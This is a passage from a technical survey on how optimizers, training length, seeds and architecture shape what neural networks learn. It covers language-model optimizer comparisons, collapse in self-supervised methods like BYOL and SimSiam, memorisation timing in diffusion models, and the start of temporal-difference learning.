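L(θ, d) − L(θ, d′) = L(θ′, d) − L(θ′, d′)

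for every pair of tokens d and d′. This means that one model's losses equal the other's plus a constant. If one model has losses of 1.0 and 4.0 on two tokens and another has 0.9 and 3.9, the property holds. It fails if the second model has losses of 0.5 and 4.3, even though the average is again 2.4.

Real models satisfy the property only approximately, so Zhang and colleagues used two measures of agreement. They divided about 21 million held-out tokens into batches of 1,024, computed each model's loss on every batch and subtracted that model's average. The first measure is

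2 × covariance / (sum of the two variances),

which equals 1 if the centred losses are identical. The second divides the squared disagreement about loss differences by the squared size of those differences, so 0 means perfect agreement.

They trained models with 124 million parameters on FineWeb, a web text dataset, using Adam, Muon, Adam-mini, Lion, SOAP and Scion. After 2,000 steps, the models trained with each of the other optimizers scored above 0.95 on the first measure and below 0.05 on the second when compared with Adam's, even in the worst of ten seeds. The agreement held when they changed learning rates, momentum, weight decay, starting weights, activation functions or the attention design. It also held between networks of width 768 and 384, but failed when the narrower network had a width of 64. They compared only Adam and Muon on models with 0.7 and 4.5 billion parameters, and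 got the same result.

Changing the training text had a much larger effect. Two models trained with Adam, one on FineWeb and the other on scientific papers or code, never reached the 0.95 threshold. For models trained on FineWeb and C4, both web text, agreement rose and then declined.

Agreement also depended on the test text. Models trained on FineWeb agreed closely on C4 but less on papers and code, where agreement generally improved with training. They did not agree on random sequences of tokens. The main experiment changed the attention design along with the optimizer, so some of the disagreement may come from the architecture. But models with 0.7 billion parameters also agreed most clearly on C4 and less on papers and code.

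One simple explanation is that some tokens are harder than others for every model. Zhang and colleagues reject it because they could train a model on a single example until its loss fell to about 0.001, which suggests that almost all of the loss is avoidable. This test does not rule out the explanation, because a model can memorise the result of one coin toss and predict it with certainty, but a model that learns from many tosses cannot do better than even odds. If models trained with different optimizers all estimate the same next-token probabilities well, their token losses will be similar. This would also explain why a different training text changes the pattern.

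They also tested whether the optimizers follow the same path at different speeds. At a matched loss of 3.588, the weights of the Adam and Muon models had a cosine similarity of only 0.38, although both models started from the same point. The optimizers therefore took different paths through weight space. This result does not show that the models behave differently, because models with very different weights can still make similar predictions.

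Zhang and colleagues did not test Nexus, and both papers found little difference between Adam and Muon, so the invariance conflicts with Nexus less directly than it may seem to. But Nexus lowered the benchmark loss by 0.03 and the pretraining loss by only 0.004. Exact invariance would require equal shifts, so it fails between AdamW and Nexus models on benchmark text.

Approximate invariance could still hold, because both measures compare disagreements with the spread of the losses, and text varies greatly in difficulty. If two models' losses are equally spread, a value of 0.05 on the second measure allows disagreements with a standard deviation of 22% of that spread. Even the closest fits at the end of training, which explained 99% of the variance, allow 10%. If batch losses had a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, 10% would be 0.03, as large as the benchmark gain from Nexus.

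Such small differences can matter for tasks that require many correct tokens in a row. In the first pair of runs, the loss on GSM8K solutions fell by 0.032 per token, which makes a 100-token solution about 25 times (e^3.2) as likely. But making one written solution more likely does not necessarily raise accuracy. In the cosine runs, the loss on GSM8K fell by 0.043 per token, while accuracy dropped by a point.

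### Rare facts and shared structure

Average benchmark results could hide differences on particular kinds of knowledge. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 160 million parameters to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, a few of whom appeared very often and most of whom appeared rarely. Whether trained with Muon, Adam or SGD with momentum, the model learned the facts about people who appeared often almost perfectly. On rare people, it did substantially better with Muon than with Adam, and better with Adam than with SGD.

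Wang and colleagues explain this by treating a weight matrix as a store of facts. If the vector s stands for a question and o for its answer, adding the matrix osᵀ to the weights stores the fact, provided different facts have vectors at right angles. At the start of training, a fact that makes up 90% of the examples contributes about nine times as much to the gradient as one that makes up 10%, so gradient descent learns the common fact proportionally faster. Muon makes the singular values of the update equal, so it learns both at about the same rate. They proved that, in a one-layer model, Muon learns all the facts almost equally well, whereas how evenly Adam learns them depends on the vectors that represent them.

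In the larger model, the parts that seem to store facts also benefited most from Muon. Muon reached a loss of 3.57 on ordinary web text after 10,000 steps, compared with 3.92 for Adam. Using Muon only for the feed-forward layers and the attention matrices that carry content gave 3.59, while using it only for the matrices that determine which tokens attend to which gave 3.89.

Muon's overall loss was also much lower than Adam's, so its advantage on rare facts could come from learning everything faster. The gap in loss also depends on model size and training set-up. Zhang and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, found a gap of only about 0.05 after 10,000 steps in their 124-million-parameter model. The one-layer experiments are better controlled because they compare optimizers at equal loss, and there Muon still learned facts more evenly than gradient descent. But the imbalance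 faded under every optimizer as all the facts became well learned, which suggests that the optimizers differ in when they learn each fact rather than in the final solution.

Learning everything at the same rate can also be a disadvantage. In the two-layer linear network from earlier, gradient flow learns strong patterns before weak ones. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) contrasts this with spectral descent, the simplified form of Muon. If a pattern has one effective weight in each layer, p and q, spectral descent increases both at the same constant rate. Their product then grows as t² and reaches the pattern's strength s at t = √s. The network therefore finishes learning a pattern of strength 1 at t = 1, before it finishes a stronger pattern of strength 4 at t = 2.

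Dragutinović and colleagues tested the consequences by adding a bright pixel to each MNIST image, whose position revealed the digit. A network could then classify the training images by shape, by the pixel or by both. SGD relied mainly on shape for longer, while Muon also began using the pixel early. At its best point in training, the SGD network was more accurate on ordinary digits without the pixel. The result reversed when the researchers made the pixel brighter, because the pixel was now the stronger pattern. SGD learned it first, while Muon learned the shape alongside it. Neither optimizer is therefore more robust to misleading features in general.

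A second experiment compares SGD with spectral descent on a linear network that has seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, connected by one shared layer. Every combination of input and output used the same mapping from four items to four vectors, but training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. Both optimizers fit the training data, but only the network trained with SGD also gave correct answers for the other 35 combinations. Its shared layer had an approximate rank of four, matching the task, while the layer trained with spectral descent had a much higher effective rank.

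Both networks reached essentially zero training loss, so this is a clear case of selection. However, the result is for a small linear network and compares spectral descent with SGD, not Muon with Adam. Dragutinović and colleagues also report that a two-layer transformer trained with Muon failed to extend a pattern to related but unseen data, while one trained with SGD succeeded. Learning at equal rates seems to help when rare facts are independent, and to hurt when the model must find a rule shared by many examples.

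### Training length and tuning

An optimizer comparison can also mislead if the models differ in how long they trained or how carefully researchers tuned them. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, show that even a model with lower loss can perform worse after fine-tuning. They took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different stages of pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on three trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterward, the three-trillion-token version scored up to three percentage points lower on instruction following and about two points lower on some standard benchmarks, similar to a version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

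The versions came from one run in which the learning rate fell over time, so they also differed in their learning rates. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise harmed its predictions. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

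Longer pretraining improves the original model but also makes it more sensitive to changes in its weights. Once its sensitivity grows faster than it improves, further pretraining makes the fine-tuned model worse. Making smaller changes to the weights during fine-tuning delays this point but also limits how much the model can learn.

The effect did not appear in a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to three trillion tokens. The smaller model had been trained on roughly 2,500 tokens per parameter when its fine-tuned performance began to fall, while the larger one had reached only about 430 at three trillion tokens. These experiments do not establish whether this ratio determines when the problem starts. If it does, the larger model would need more than 17 trillion tokens to show the effect.

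Hyperparameters can also make models with similar losses behave differently. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in the strength of weight decay during pretraining. Some had similar pretraining losses but different downstream results, and the setting with the lowest pretraining loss was not always the best for later tasks. A researcher who compares AdamW and Muon at different weight decays could therefore mistake an effect of weight decay for an effect of the optimizer.

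Tuning each optimizer for the lowest loss, as most benchmark studies do, does not remove this problem, because the setting that gives the lowest pretraining loss may not be the best for later use. *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026), a survey of optimizers for language models, also warns of the effects of tuning and scale that Wen and colleagues measured. The Nexus experiments used the same settings for AdamW and Nexus apart from γ, so their comparison is cleaner than most. The two schedules still gave very different results on GSM8K.

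### When only the random seed changes

Two runs with the same optimizer and settings also produce different models, because the random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the seed. On test sentences like those used in training, accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. They then tested the copies on pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "the judge thanked the actor" and "the actor thanked the judge". The first sentence does not imply the second, but some copies answered as if it always did. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

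D'Amour and colleagues (2020) found the same problem in image classification, medical imaging and language processing, and called it underspecification. The training task only partly determines a model's behaviour, and the rest depends on chance details of the training run. For example, image classifiers with almost identical accuracy on normal test photographs differed much more in accuracy on blurred or pixelated ones.

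Pretraining from scratch may be more consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues (2025) pretrained five small Pythia language models again with nine new seeds each and found that all but a few runs developed similarly. Zhang and colleagues also found that models trained from independent starting weights soon had difficulty with the same text. But models that behave alike on ordinary text can still differ greatly on unusual inputs, as McCoy and colleagues' experiment shows.

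A convincing comparison of optimizers must therefore show that changing the optimizer matters more than changing the seed. Cortesi and colleagues did this for forecasts of share-price volatility, using 13 runs of each combination of network and optimizer. They divided the average distance between Adam's and Muon's forecasts by the average distance between repeated runs of the same optimizer. A ratio of one would mean that changing the optimizer made no more difference than repeating the run. The ratio was 2.08 for a plain feed-forward network, about 1.4 for a convolutional and a recurrent network, and 1.13 for a transformer.

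In the runs with identical starting weights and batches, feed-forward networks trained with SGD and Adam differed in typical forecast error by 0.00002, while their individual forecasts differed by about 0.06 on the same scale. Changing the optimizer had more effect than rerunning the same one in every comparison except Adam versus Muon on a transformer. That combination is the closest to current language-model training, although the networks were small and the task was very different.

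## Objectives whose exact minimum is useless: self-supervised learning and diffusion

A language model with a lower next-token loss is usually better, although two models with equal loss can differ. But in some kinds of self-supervised learning, and in diffusion models trained on a finite set of images, the network with the lowest possible loss is useless. The self-supervised network gives every photograph the same description, and the diffusion model can only copy its training images. Both kinds of training still produce useful networks, so something other than the objective must keep the weights away from its minimum. This is the strongest argument that training dynamics matter. It is not only an argument about hidden biases of SGD, because self-supervised methods deliberately change the update rule and a diffusion model's architecture may prevent some of the copying.

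### Two views, a predictor and a blocked gradient

Self-supervised learning on images trains an encoder without labels. The encoder is a network that turns a photograph into a list of numbers, called its representation, for use in later tasks. Training makes two randomly altered views of each photograph, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and rewards the encoder for giving both views similar representations. An encoder that gives every photograph the same representation does this perfectly, an outcome researchers call collapse.

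Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, introduced a method, BYOL, that avoids collapse without ever comparing different photographs. It uses two copies of the encoder. The online copy processes one view, and a small extra network, the predictor, uses the result to guess what the target copy outputs for the other view. Gradients change only the online copy and the predictor. The target's weights ξ slowly follow the online weights θ:

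ξ ← τξ + (1 − τ)θ, with τ between 0.996 and 1.

A linear classifier trained on the frozen representations of a BYOL-trained ResNet-50 reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet.

The idea came from a simpler experiment. A linear classifier using the representations of an untrained, randomly initialised network was 1.4% accurate. Grill and colleagues then trained a second network to predict the first one's outputs, and a linear classifier using the second network's representations was 18.8% accurate. Training on poor targets can therefore produce a better representation, which can supply the next targets. This is the feedback route, because the network's weights determine the targets it learns from.

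Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, removed the slow copy. In their method, SimSiam, one encoder turns the two views into z₁ and z₂, and a predictor turns these into p₁ and p₂. The loss is

−½ cos(p₁, stop(z₂)) − ½ cos(p₂, stop(z₁)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The stop-gradient operation, stop, treats its argument as a constant when the software computes the gradient. It leaves the value of the loss unchanged but blocks one of the two ways of lowering it, moving the target towards the prediction.

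| Version of SimSiam | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Standard | 67.7% |
| No stop-gradient | 0.1% |
| No predictor | 0.1% |
| Predictor fixed at random weights | 1.5% |
| No batch normalisation in the projection and prediction layers | 34.6% |

Random guessing scores 0.1%. Without the stop-gradient, the loss quickly reached −1, its lowest possible value, and the outputs became constant. The architecture and other settings matched the standard run, so they are not enough to prevent collapse. The last two versions failed for other reasons. With a fixed predictor, the loss stayed high, and Chen and He attribute the low score without batch normalisation to difficult optimisation.

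Removing the predictor has the same effect as removing the stop-gradient. Half of the loss then pulls z₁ towards z₂, and the other half pulls z₂ towards z₁. Together they give the gradient the similarity would have without the stop-gradient, scaled by ½.

### Why the weights can avoid collapse

Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, explained this behaviour with a linear model. Its smallest version has one weight w in the encoder and one weight p in the predictor. Each view is a number x with an average square of 1, plus independent noise of variance σ². The expected squared error is

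½E[(pwx₁ − wx₂)²] = ½w²[(1 + σ²)(1 + p²) − 2p].

The expression in brackets is always positive when there is noise, so the only minimum is the collapsed encoder, w = 0. Ordinary gradient flow moves w straight toward zero. For σ² = 1, the expression is at least 1.5, so w shrinks at least as fast as e^(−1.5t).

With the stop-gradient, wx₂ counts as a constant. Let λ be the weight decay and α the predictor's learning rate relative to the encoder's. The equations become

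dw/dt = pw[1 − (1 + σ²)p] − λw

dp/dt = αw²[1 − (1 + σ²)p] − λp.

Now the bracket is positive whenever p is below 1/(1 + σ²). If p is also positive and weight decay is weak enough, both weights grow. Training enlarges the prediction because it is too small. This also enlarges the encoder, and so the next target. Without a predictor, p is fixed at 1, the bracket equals −σ², and w shrinks to zero, which matches SimSiam's failure in the table.

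A full linear encoder has many directions. Tian and colleagues showed that, under some conditions, the predictor's eigenvectors gradually line up with those of the correlation matrix of the encoder's outputs. Each direction then follows its own copy of the two equations, in which p is an eigenvalue of the predictor and w² an eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. The equations also imply that

w² − p²/α

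shrinks like e^(−2λt). With α = 1 and positive weights, w therefore approaches p, and the pair reduces to a single equation,

dp/dt = p²[1 − (1 + σ²)p] − λp.

Its stable points depend on the weight decay. For σ² = 1 they are:

| Weight decay λ | Stable values of p | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | Every positive start grows to 0.5 |
| 0.08 | 0 and 0.4 | Starts below 0.1 collapse and starts above 0.1 reach 0.4 |
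| Above 0.125 | 0 | Every start collapses |

Weight decay thus makes collapse stable, and too much of it makes collapse unavoidable. A moderate amount is still useful because it ties the encoder to the predictor and removes the influence of the starting weights. On STL-10, a set of small photographs, BYOL with a linear predictor reached 74.5% accuracy with a little weight decay and 70.6% with none.

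Without weight decay, a faster predictor (larger α) also involves a tradeoff: it prevents collapse from more starting points, but w² grows less. Starting with w² above p²/α is enough to avoid collapse, and w² grows by the increase in p² divided by α. From a start near zero with σ² = 1, w² reaches about 0.25 if α = 1 but only 0.0025 if α = 100. This may be why an always-optimal predictor works badly. When Tian and colleagues computed the best linear predictor for every batch, accuracy on STL-10 was about 41%, compared with 74% to 75% for a predictor trained by gradient descent.

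BYOL's slow target adds a third effect. If the target's weights are r times the online weights, r replaces the 1 in the brackets, and p moves toward r/(1 + σ²). While the encoder's weights grow quickly, r is small, so this value is low. As growth slows, r rises to 1 and the value rises with it. According to the theory, a low value early in training helps keep the predictor aligned with the encoder. With a symmetric linear predictor, BYOL reached 75.1% on STL-10 with the slow target and 36.6% without it. But a target that moves too slowly delays training, and a small r also widens the range of initializations that lead to collapse.

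The theory assumes data that vary equally in all directions, a symmetric predictor and a target proportional to the online encoder. Its best support is DirectPred, a method inspired by the theory that computes the predictor from the correlations of the encoder's outputs instead of training it. It sets each p to about √(w²) plus a small constant. On ImageNet, DirectPred scored 72.4%, compared with 69.9% for a trained linear predictor and 72.5% for BYOL's usual two-layer predictor.

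### Training that descends no loss

Grill and colleagues suspected that BYOL does not perform gradient descent on any loss. *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Ponce, Terver and colleagues, 2025) proved this for squared error and almost all data, with or without the slow target. In the one-weight model, if the two update directions came from a single function, the derivative of dw/dt with respect to p would equal the derivative of dp/dt with respect to w. With α = 1, these derivatives are w − 2(1 + σ²)pw and 2w − 2(1 + σ²)pw, which differ by w.

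It therefore makes more sense here to ask which equilibria exist and whether they are stable than to ask which minimum training selects. Ponce and colleagues showed, without several of the earlier proof's assumptions, that ordinary gradient flow always collapses in the linear case. They also proved that the non-collapsed equilibria of the stop-gradient and slow-target methods are generally stable, so a network that gets close to one stays close, though it isn't guaranteed to get there. In 10,000 simulations with one-dimensional inputs, 82.0% of runs with the stop-gradient and 92.8% with the slow target reached a useful equilibrium, and the rest collapsed.

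Their results on real data were less clear-cut. They trained a video encoder for 300,000 steps with simplified code from V-JEPA, a leading self-supervised video model. The weights never settled. Classification accuracy rose at first. Late in the run, it declined with the stop-gradient alone and levelled off with the slow target. The objective was lowest early in training, so a developer could not have used it to decide when to stop.

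Collapse can also occur when labels are available. In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026), a network learns to match representations of images with representations of their labels. When it was trained on MNIST digits without a stop-gradient, the loss fell much further but the representations collapsed. With a stop-gradient, the loss levelled off and training accuracy remained high.

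### Losses that penalise collapse

Other self-supervised methods include a penalty for collapse in the loss itself, so their minimum is not useless, but it is usually not unique either. Barlow Twins, for example, requires each dimension of the representation to agree between the two views and to be uncorrelated with the other dimensions. Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, solved a linear version with the loss

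‖WΓWᵀ − I‖²,

where W is the encoder's weight matrix and Γ describes how the inputs correlate across the two views. An encoder that outputs zero for everything has a loss of d, the number of dimensions in the representation.

Suppose the representation has one dimension and Γ has eigenvalues 1 and 0.25. The loss is (w₁² + w₂²/4 − 1)², which is zero at (1, 0), at (0, 2) and at every other point on the ellipse w₁² + w₂²/4 = 1. If both weights start at 0.01, the first initially grows like e^(4t) and the second like e^t. Training ends near (1, 0.03), very close to the smallest-norm solution, (1, 0). The paper proves that the smallest-norm solution always uses the directions in which the views correlate most strongly, and its analysis shows that training from small weights leads to it.

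With more dimensions, the encoder learns one direction at a time. A direction with eigenvalue γ and starting weight s₀ stays negligible until about

t = −log(s₀²γ)/(8γ),

and then grows quickly to its final size. For the eigenvalues 1 and 0.25 and a starting weight of 0.01, these times are 1.15 and 5.30. A run that stops at t = 3 has a representation with one useful dimension instead of two. In the two-layer linear networks of supervised learning, the same kind of race comes from depth, but here the loss causes it even in a single layer. ResNets trained with Barlow Twins and two other methods, SimCLR and VICReg, also gained dimensions in steps. The steps were clearest with small starting weights but remained visible with realistic settings.

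SimCLR is a contrastive method, which pulls together the two views of one photograph and pushes apart views of different photographs. A related loss is easier to calculate by hand:

−2E[f(x) · f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x) · f(x⁻))²],

where x⁺ is another view of the same photograph and x⁻ a view of a random one. A constant representation can reach −1 at best. An encoder that sends half of the photographs to (√2, 0) and the other half to (0, √2) reaches −2, so collapse is no longer the minimum.

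However, the loss is −2 for any division into halves that keeps the two views of each photograph together. A random division, which is useless for later classification, therefore has the same loss as one that separates cats from dogs and allows a perfect classifier. Earlier theory avoided this problem by assuming that views of different dogs overlap, so that a crop of one could equally have come from another. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, tested this assumption by training a network to identify which of 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of the same class a new view came from. The network was right more than 99.5% of the time, so in practice the views hardly overlap.

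They also built an example in which the loss is a very poor predictor of later performance. Each input is a list of entries equal to +1 or −1, the label depends only on the first few entries, and each view shrinks the remaining entries by a random factor.

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy of a later classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed ideal solution | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed spurious solution | 4.939 | 50% |
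| Nonlinear network, Adam | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Nonlinear network, Adam and weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear network | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The problem lies in the expected loss itself, so overfitting does not explain the differences. The two nonlinear networks differ only in weight decay and have almost the same loss, but their accuracies are 15 points apart (each accuracy varied by four or five points between runs). The linear network has the highest loss but nearly perfect accuracy, because it cannot express the spurious solutions.

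Architecture had a similar effect on photographs. Saunshi and colleagues added a few pseudorandom pixels that identified each CIFAR-10 image. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer used these pixels to reach a very low loss, but classifiers trained on their representations did little better than guessing. A ResNet did not use the pixels and had a higher loss, but a classifier trained on its representations did well. With SimCLR's usual alterations and unmodified images, the three architectures performed similarly, so the risk of a low loss with poor representations is greatest when the alterations leave an easy shortcut.

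Follow-up work also emphasises architecture. HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, showed that an encoder of limited capacity recovers the groupings that suit its architecture and ignores many others in the data. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that when the training pairs are not diverse enough, contrastive learning fails to recover the structure behind the data at any dataset size, unless the encoder's design rules out the wrong solutions. For contrastive learning, then, there is strong evidence that something besides the loss must select the solution, but much weaker evidence that the optimizer does so.

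### What a diffusion model learns

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many small steps. Its training starts from the reverse process, which gradually turns an image x₀ into noise. At time t the noisy image is

x = e^(−t)x₀ + √Δ · ξ, with Δ = 1 − e^(−2t),

where ξ is standard Gaussian noise. Let P_t(x) be the probability density of noisy images at time t. The score, s(x, t) = ∇log P_t(x), is the direction in which this density rises fastest. Following the score while t decreases turns pure noise into a sample from the original distribution.

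Nobody knows the true score for photographs, so a network learns it by estimating the noise in training images. Its loss is the average of

‖√Δ · s(x, t) + ξ‖².

For a squared error, the best answer at x is the average of the correct answers over all the cases that could have produced x. Since ξ = (x − e^(−t)x₀)/√Δ, the best score is

s(x, t) = (e^(−t)E[x₀ | x] − x)/Δ.

If the training set contains n images, x₀ can only be one of them. Bayes' rule gives image xᵢ a weight wᵢ proportional to

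exp(−‖x − e^(−t)xᵢ‖²/(2Δ)),

so the exact minimiser of the training loss is

s(x, t) = (1/Δ) Σ wᵢ(e^(−t)xᵢ − x).

This is a weighted pull towards the training images, each multiplied by e^(−t). For example, a training set might contain two one-pixel images, with brightness −1 and 1, and the noisy value might be 0.3. When the noise is strong (Δ = 0.9), the weights are 45% on −1 and 55% on 1, so the pull is towards a point near the middle. When the noise is weak (Δ = 0.01), almost all the weight is on 1. By the end of sampling, every value has moved to −1 or 1, even if real pixels take every brightness in between.

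A diffusion model trained on photographs would likewise generate only copies of them if it minimised the training loss exactly. A supervised classifier can fit every training example and still predict well, but Marion and Wu (2026) stress in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a diffusion model cannot both memorise its training set completely and generate new images. Adding data is not a practical remedy, because the exact minimiser stops copying only if the number of training images grows exponentially with their dimension.

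### Good samples first, copies later

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured when diffusion models begin to copy their training images. They trained U-Nets, a type of convolutional network common in diffusion models, on 128 to 32,768 faces from the CelebA dataset, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels in greyscale. The main network had four million weights, and they trained it using SGD with momentum. At intervals they generated 10,000 images and counted one as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

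Image quality peaked after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the number of training images. Copies of training images appeared much later, after roughly 300 steps per image in the training set. The last column is the length of the period in which training can safely stop, calculated from these two figures.

| Training images | Copying begins at about | Steps between good samples and copying |
|---|---|---|
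| 256 | 77,000 steps | None |
| 1,024 | 307,000 steps | 207,000 |
| 32,768 | 9.8 million steps | 9.7 million |

A developer training on 1,024 images could therefore stop at 200,000 steps. With 512 images that would be too late, because copying would begin at about 154,000. The measurements are consistent with this: the network trained on 1,024 faces produced no copies at 190,000 steps, but 47.2% of its images were copies at 1.62 million. If the rule held for a million images, copying would begin after 300 million steps, although the experiments do not go nearly that far.

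The delay before copying grew in proportion to the dataset even when Bonnaire and colleagues used the full dataset at every step, for up to 512 faces. Every network had then seen each image equally often after a given number of steps, so the delay did not arise because images in larger datasets appear in fewer batches. Nor did it require minibatch noise. With Adam, on a simpler synthetic dataset, both stages occurred after far fewer steps, and the time before copying still grew linearly with dataset size.

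The proposed mechanism is that networks learn smooth functions before irregular ones. At low noise, the true score is smoother than the exact minimiser, which changes abruptly between neighbouring training images. Bonnaire and colleagues proved a version of this for a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer. Its training equations are linear, so each direction in weight space has its own learning time, the inverse of an eigenvalue. In a strongly overparametrised network, the eigenvalues form two well-separated groups. The learning times do not depend on n for the group that corresponds to the general shape of the score, but grow in proportion to n for the group that corresponds to details of the training set.

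Wider U-Nets produced good images sooner but also started copying training images sooner. Both times were inversely proportional to width, so the smallest dataset that left a safe interval between them was about the same across widths. Marion and Wu trained U-Nets with 3 to 201 million weights on up to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and also found that larger networks memorised earlier. The larger networks reached better image quality before that point, so choosing a small network to prevent copying sacrifices some image quality.

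In their runs, the distance between the distributions of generated and real images fell, then unexpectedly rose and fell again, although the training loss was already low during the rise. The same thing happened whether they compared the generated images with training or test images, so ordinary overfitting cannot explain it. They also tested whether the network was learning different noise levels at different speeds and found no meaningful pattern. The effect did not appear in similar experiments on ImageNet. So, at least on CIFAR-10, stopping training before copying begins does not guarantee good images.

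The learning rate offers another dynamical explanation. Marion and Wu recount that a 2025 study they both worked on argued that gradient descent with a large learning rate cannot settle at the memorising solution, because that solution is too sharp to be stable. This is the same stability limit as in supervised training, but here avoiding the sharp minimum is clearly useful because it means avoiding memorisation. The argument concerns only where training can end. The CelebA networks did eventually memorise with a learning rate of 0.01, so the stability limit does not explain why their early samples contained no copies.

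### Networks that cannot represent the copying solution

Architectural accounts hold that practical networks either cannot express the exact minimiser or strongly favour other functions. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, derived the consequences of two restrictions, locality and equivariance. Locality means that the network's output at a pixel depends only on a neighbourhood of that pixel, and equivariance means that the network applies the same rule everywhere in the image.

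The best score under these restrictions again consists of weighted pulls towards training data, but each patch has its own weights. One corner of the image may move towards a patch from one photograph and the next corner towards a patch from another, possibly taken from a different position. The result is a mosaic of training patches. If an image consisted of 16 separate patches and each could come from any of 100 photographs, there would be 100¹⁶, or 10³², combinations, though most would not fit together.

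The theory predicts individual images, so it is unusually easy to test. Kamb and Ganguli compared its predictions with the outputs of trained networks that use only convolutions, after calibrating one quantity that varies with the noise level. The median r², the share of variation that the prediction explains, was between 0.94 and 0.96 on CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST, MNIST and CelebA. This is strong evidence that these networks behave like the restricted minimiser, and the calculation doesn't require a model of how SGD moved the weights.

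Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, proposed a less rigid bias. They argued that convolutional networks remove noise by describing an image as a sum of oscillating patterns that adapt to its shapes, which gives similar results for different training sets from the same source. They tested for this similarity by training two networks on separate sets of images and comparing what they produced from the same noise.

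This bias may be specific to convolutional networks. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found further evidence for harmonic patterns in U-Nets, but transformers did not appear to induce them. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) lists the statistics of the data as another possible source of locality, besides the architecture. Pixels in a photograph correlate most with their neighbours, so a network that can use the whole image might still learn to use mainly nearby pixels.

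### Telling the two accounts apart

The most direct test is to keep training the same network on the same data. If the architecture makes copying impossible, copies should never appear. The U-Net trained on 1,024 faces went from producing no copies to producing 47.2% copies, so its architecture could represent them, and its early images were original because it had not yet trained long enough to copy. That network included attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other. Kamb and Ganguli's theory covers only purely convolutional networks, so the two results do not conflict.

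Dataset size separates the accounts in another way. Bonnaire and colleagues expect that beyond some number of images, which depends on the network, a model lacks the capacity to memorise however long it trains. In their random-feature model, this happens when images outnumber hidden neurons. For the U-Nets, they measured the smallest dataset that avoided copying at one, three and eight times the training time needed for good samples. This minimum size grew with each extension, so over this range training time still determined whether the model copied. They expect the minimum to stop growing eventually, but their runs were too short to find where.

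Marion and Wu conclude that early stopping and the linear delay largely explain why large diffusion models do not memorise. They consider what a model learns before that point the more important open question, and architecture could well be a large part of the answer. A network might generate new images because training stopped in time, while the kind of image might depend on locality and other design choices. They kept the architecture fixed in their experiments because architectures are hard to compare fairly, so they could not measure its contribution.

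Large models do sometimes copy their training images. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues extracted near-exact copies from several models, including Imagen, for which no overfitting had been reported. Even when memorization is delayed for a dataset as a whole, a model can still memorize some of its images.

Milder dependence on the training set begins even earlier. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) trained 15 networks on separate sets of 1,024 CelebA faces and generated images from the same noise. The networks' images first became more alike, as they would if all the networks were learning the same distribution. But well before the test loss reached its minimum, the images began to diverge, and each network's images moved towards its own training faces. The share of generated images that counted as copies under the usual test stayed below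 0.1%. A network can lower its average denoising loss on unseen images while also relying on individual training faces.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues found a similar bias without a network or any training. They used a simple formula for the score, with one setting that controls how tightly generated data concentrate around the training examples. On synthetic data, the setting with the lowest test loss still produced samples that were too close to the training set. The bias therefore requires neither SGD nor a network architecture, and a developer who trains on medical or other private images cannot rely on stopping at the lowest test loss to prevent memorisation. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) suggests the more targeted precaution of controlling what the model learns at intermediate noise levels, where it finds that the risk of memorisation is concentrated.

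## Learning from moving data and targets: reinforcement learning and continual learning

BYOL and SimSiam compute their targets from their own weights, but their training images stay the same. In reinforcement learning, both the targets and the data can change as the weights change. This feedback alters several results from supervised learning. Extra updates on early data can leave a network unable to learn from later data, and a bias that helps a classifier generalise can make value estimates worse.

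### Learning from an estimate

A reinforcement learning agent, such as a program that plays a video game, observes a state s and chooses an action a. The environment returns a reward r and a new state s′. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on under its policy, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away adds 0.35 to the value.

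One way to train a value network V(s; w) is to finish the game, add up the discounted rewards and fit that total by ordinary regression. Temporal-difference (TD) learning instead updates the weights after every step, using the network's own estimate in place of the rewards still to come:

w ← w + η [r + γV(s′; w) − V(s; w)] ∇V(s; w).

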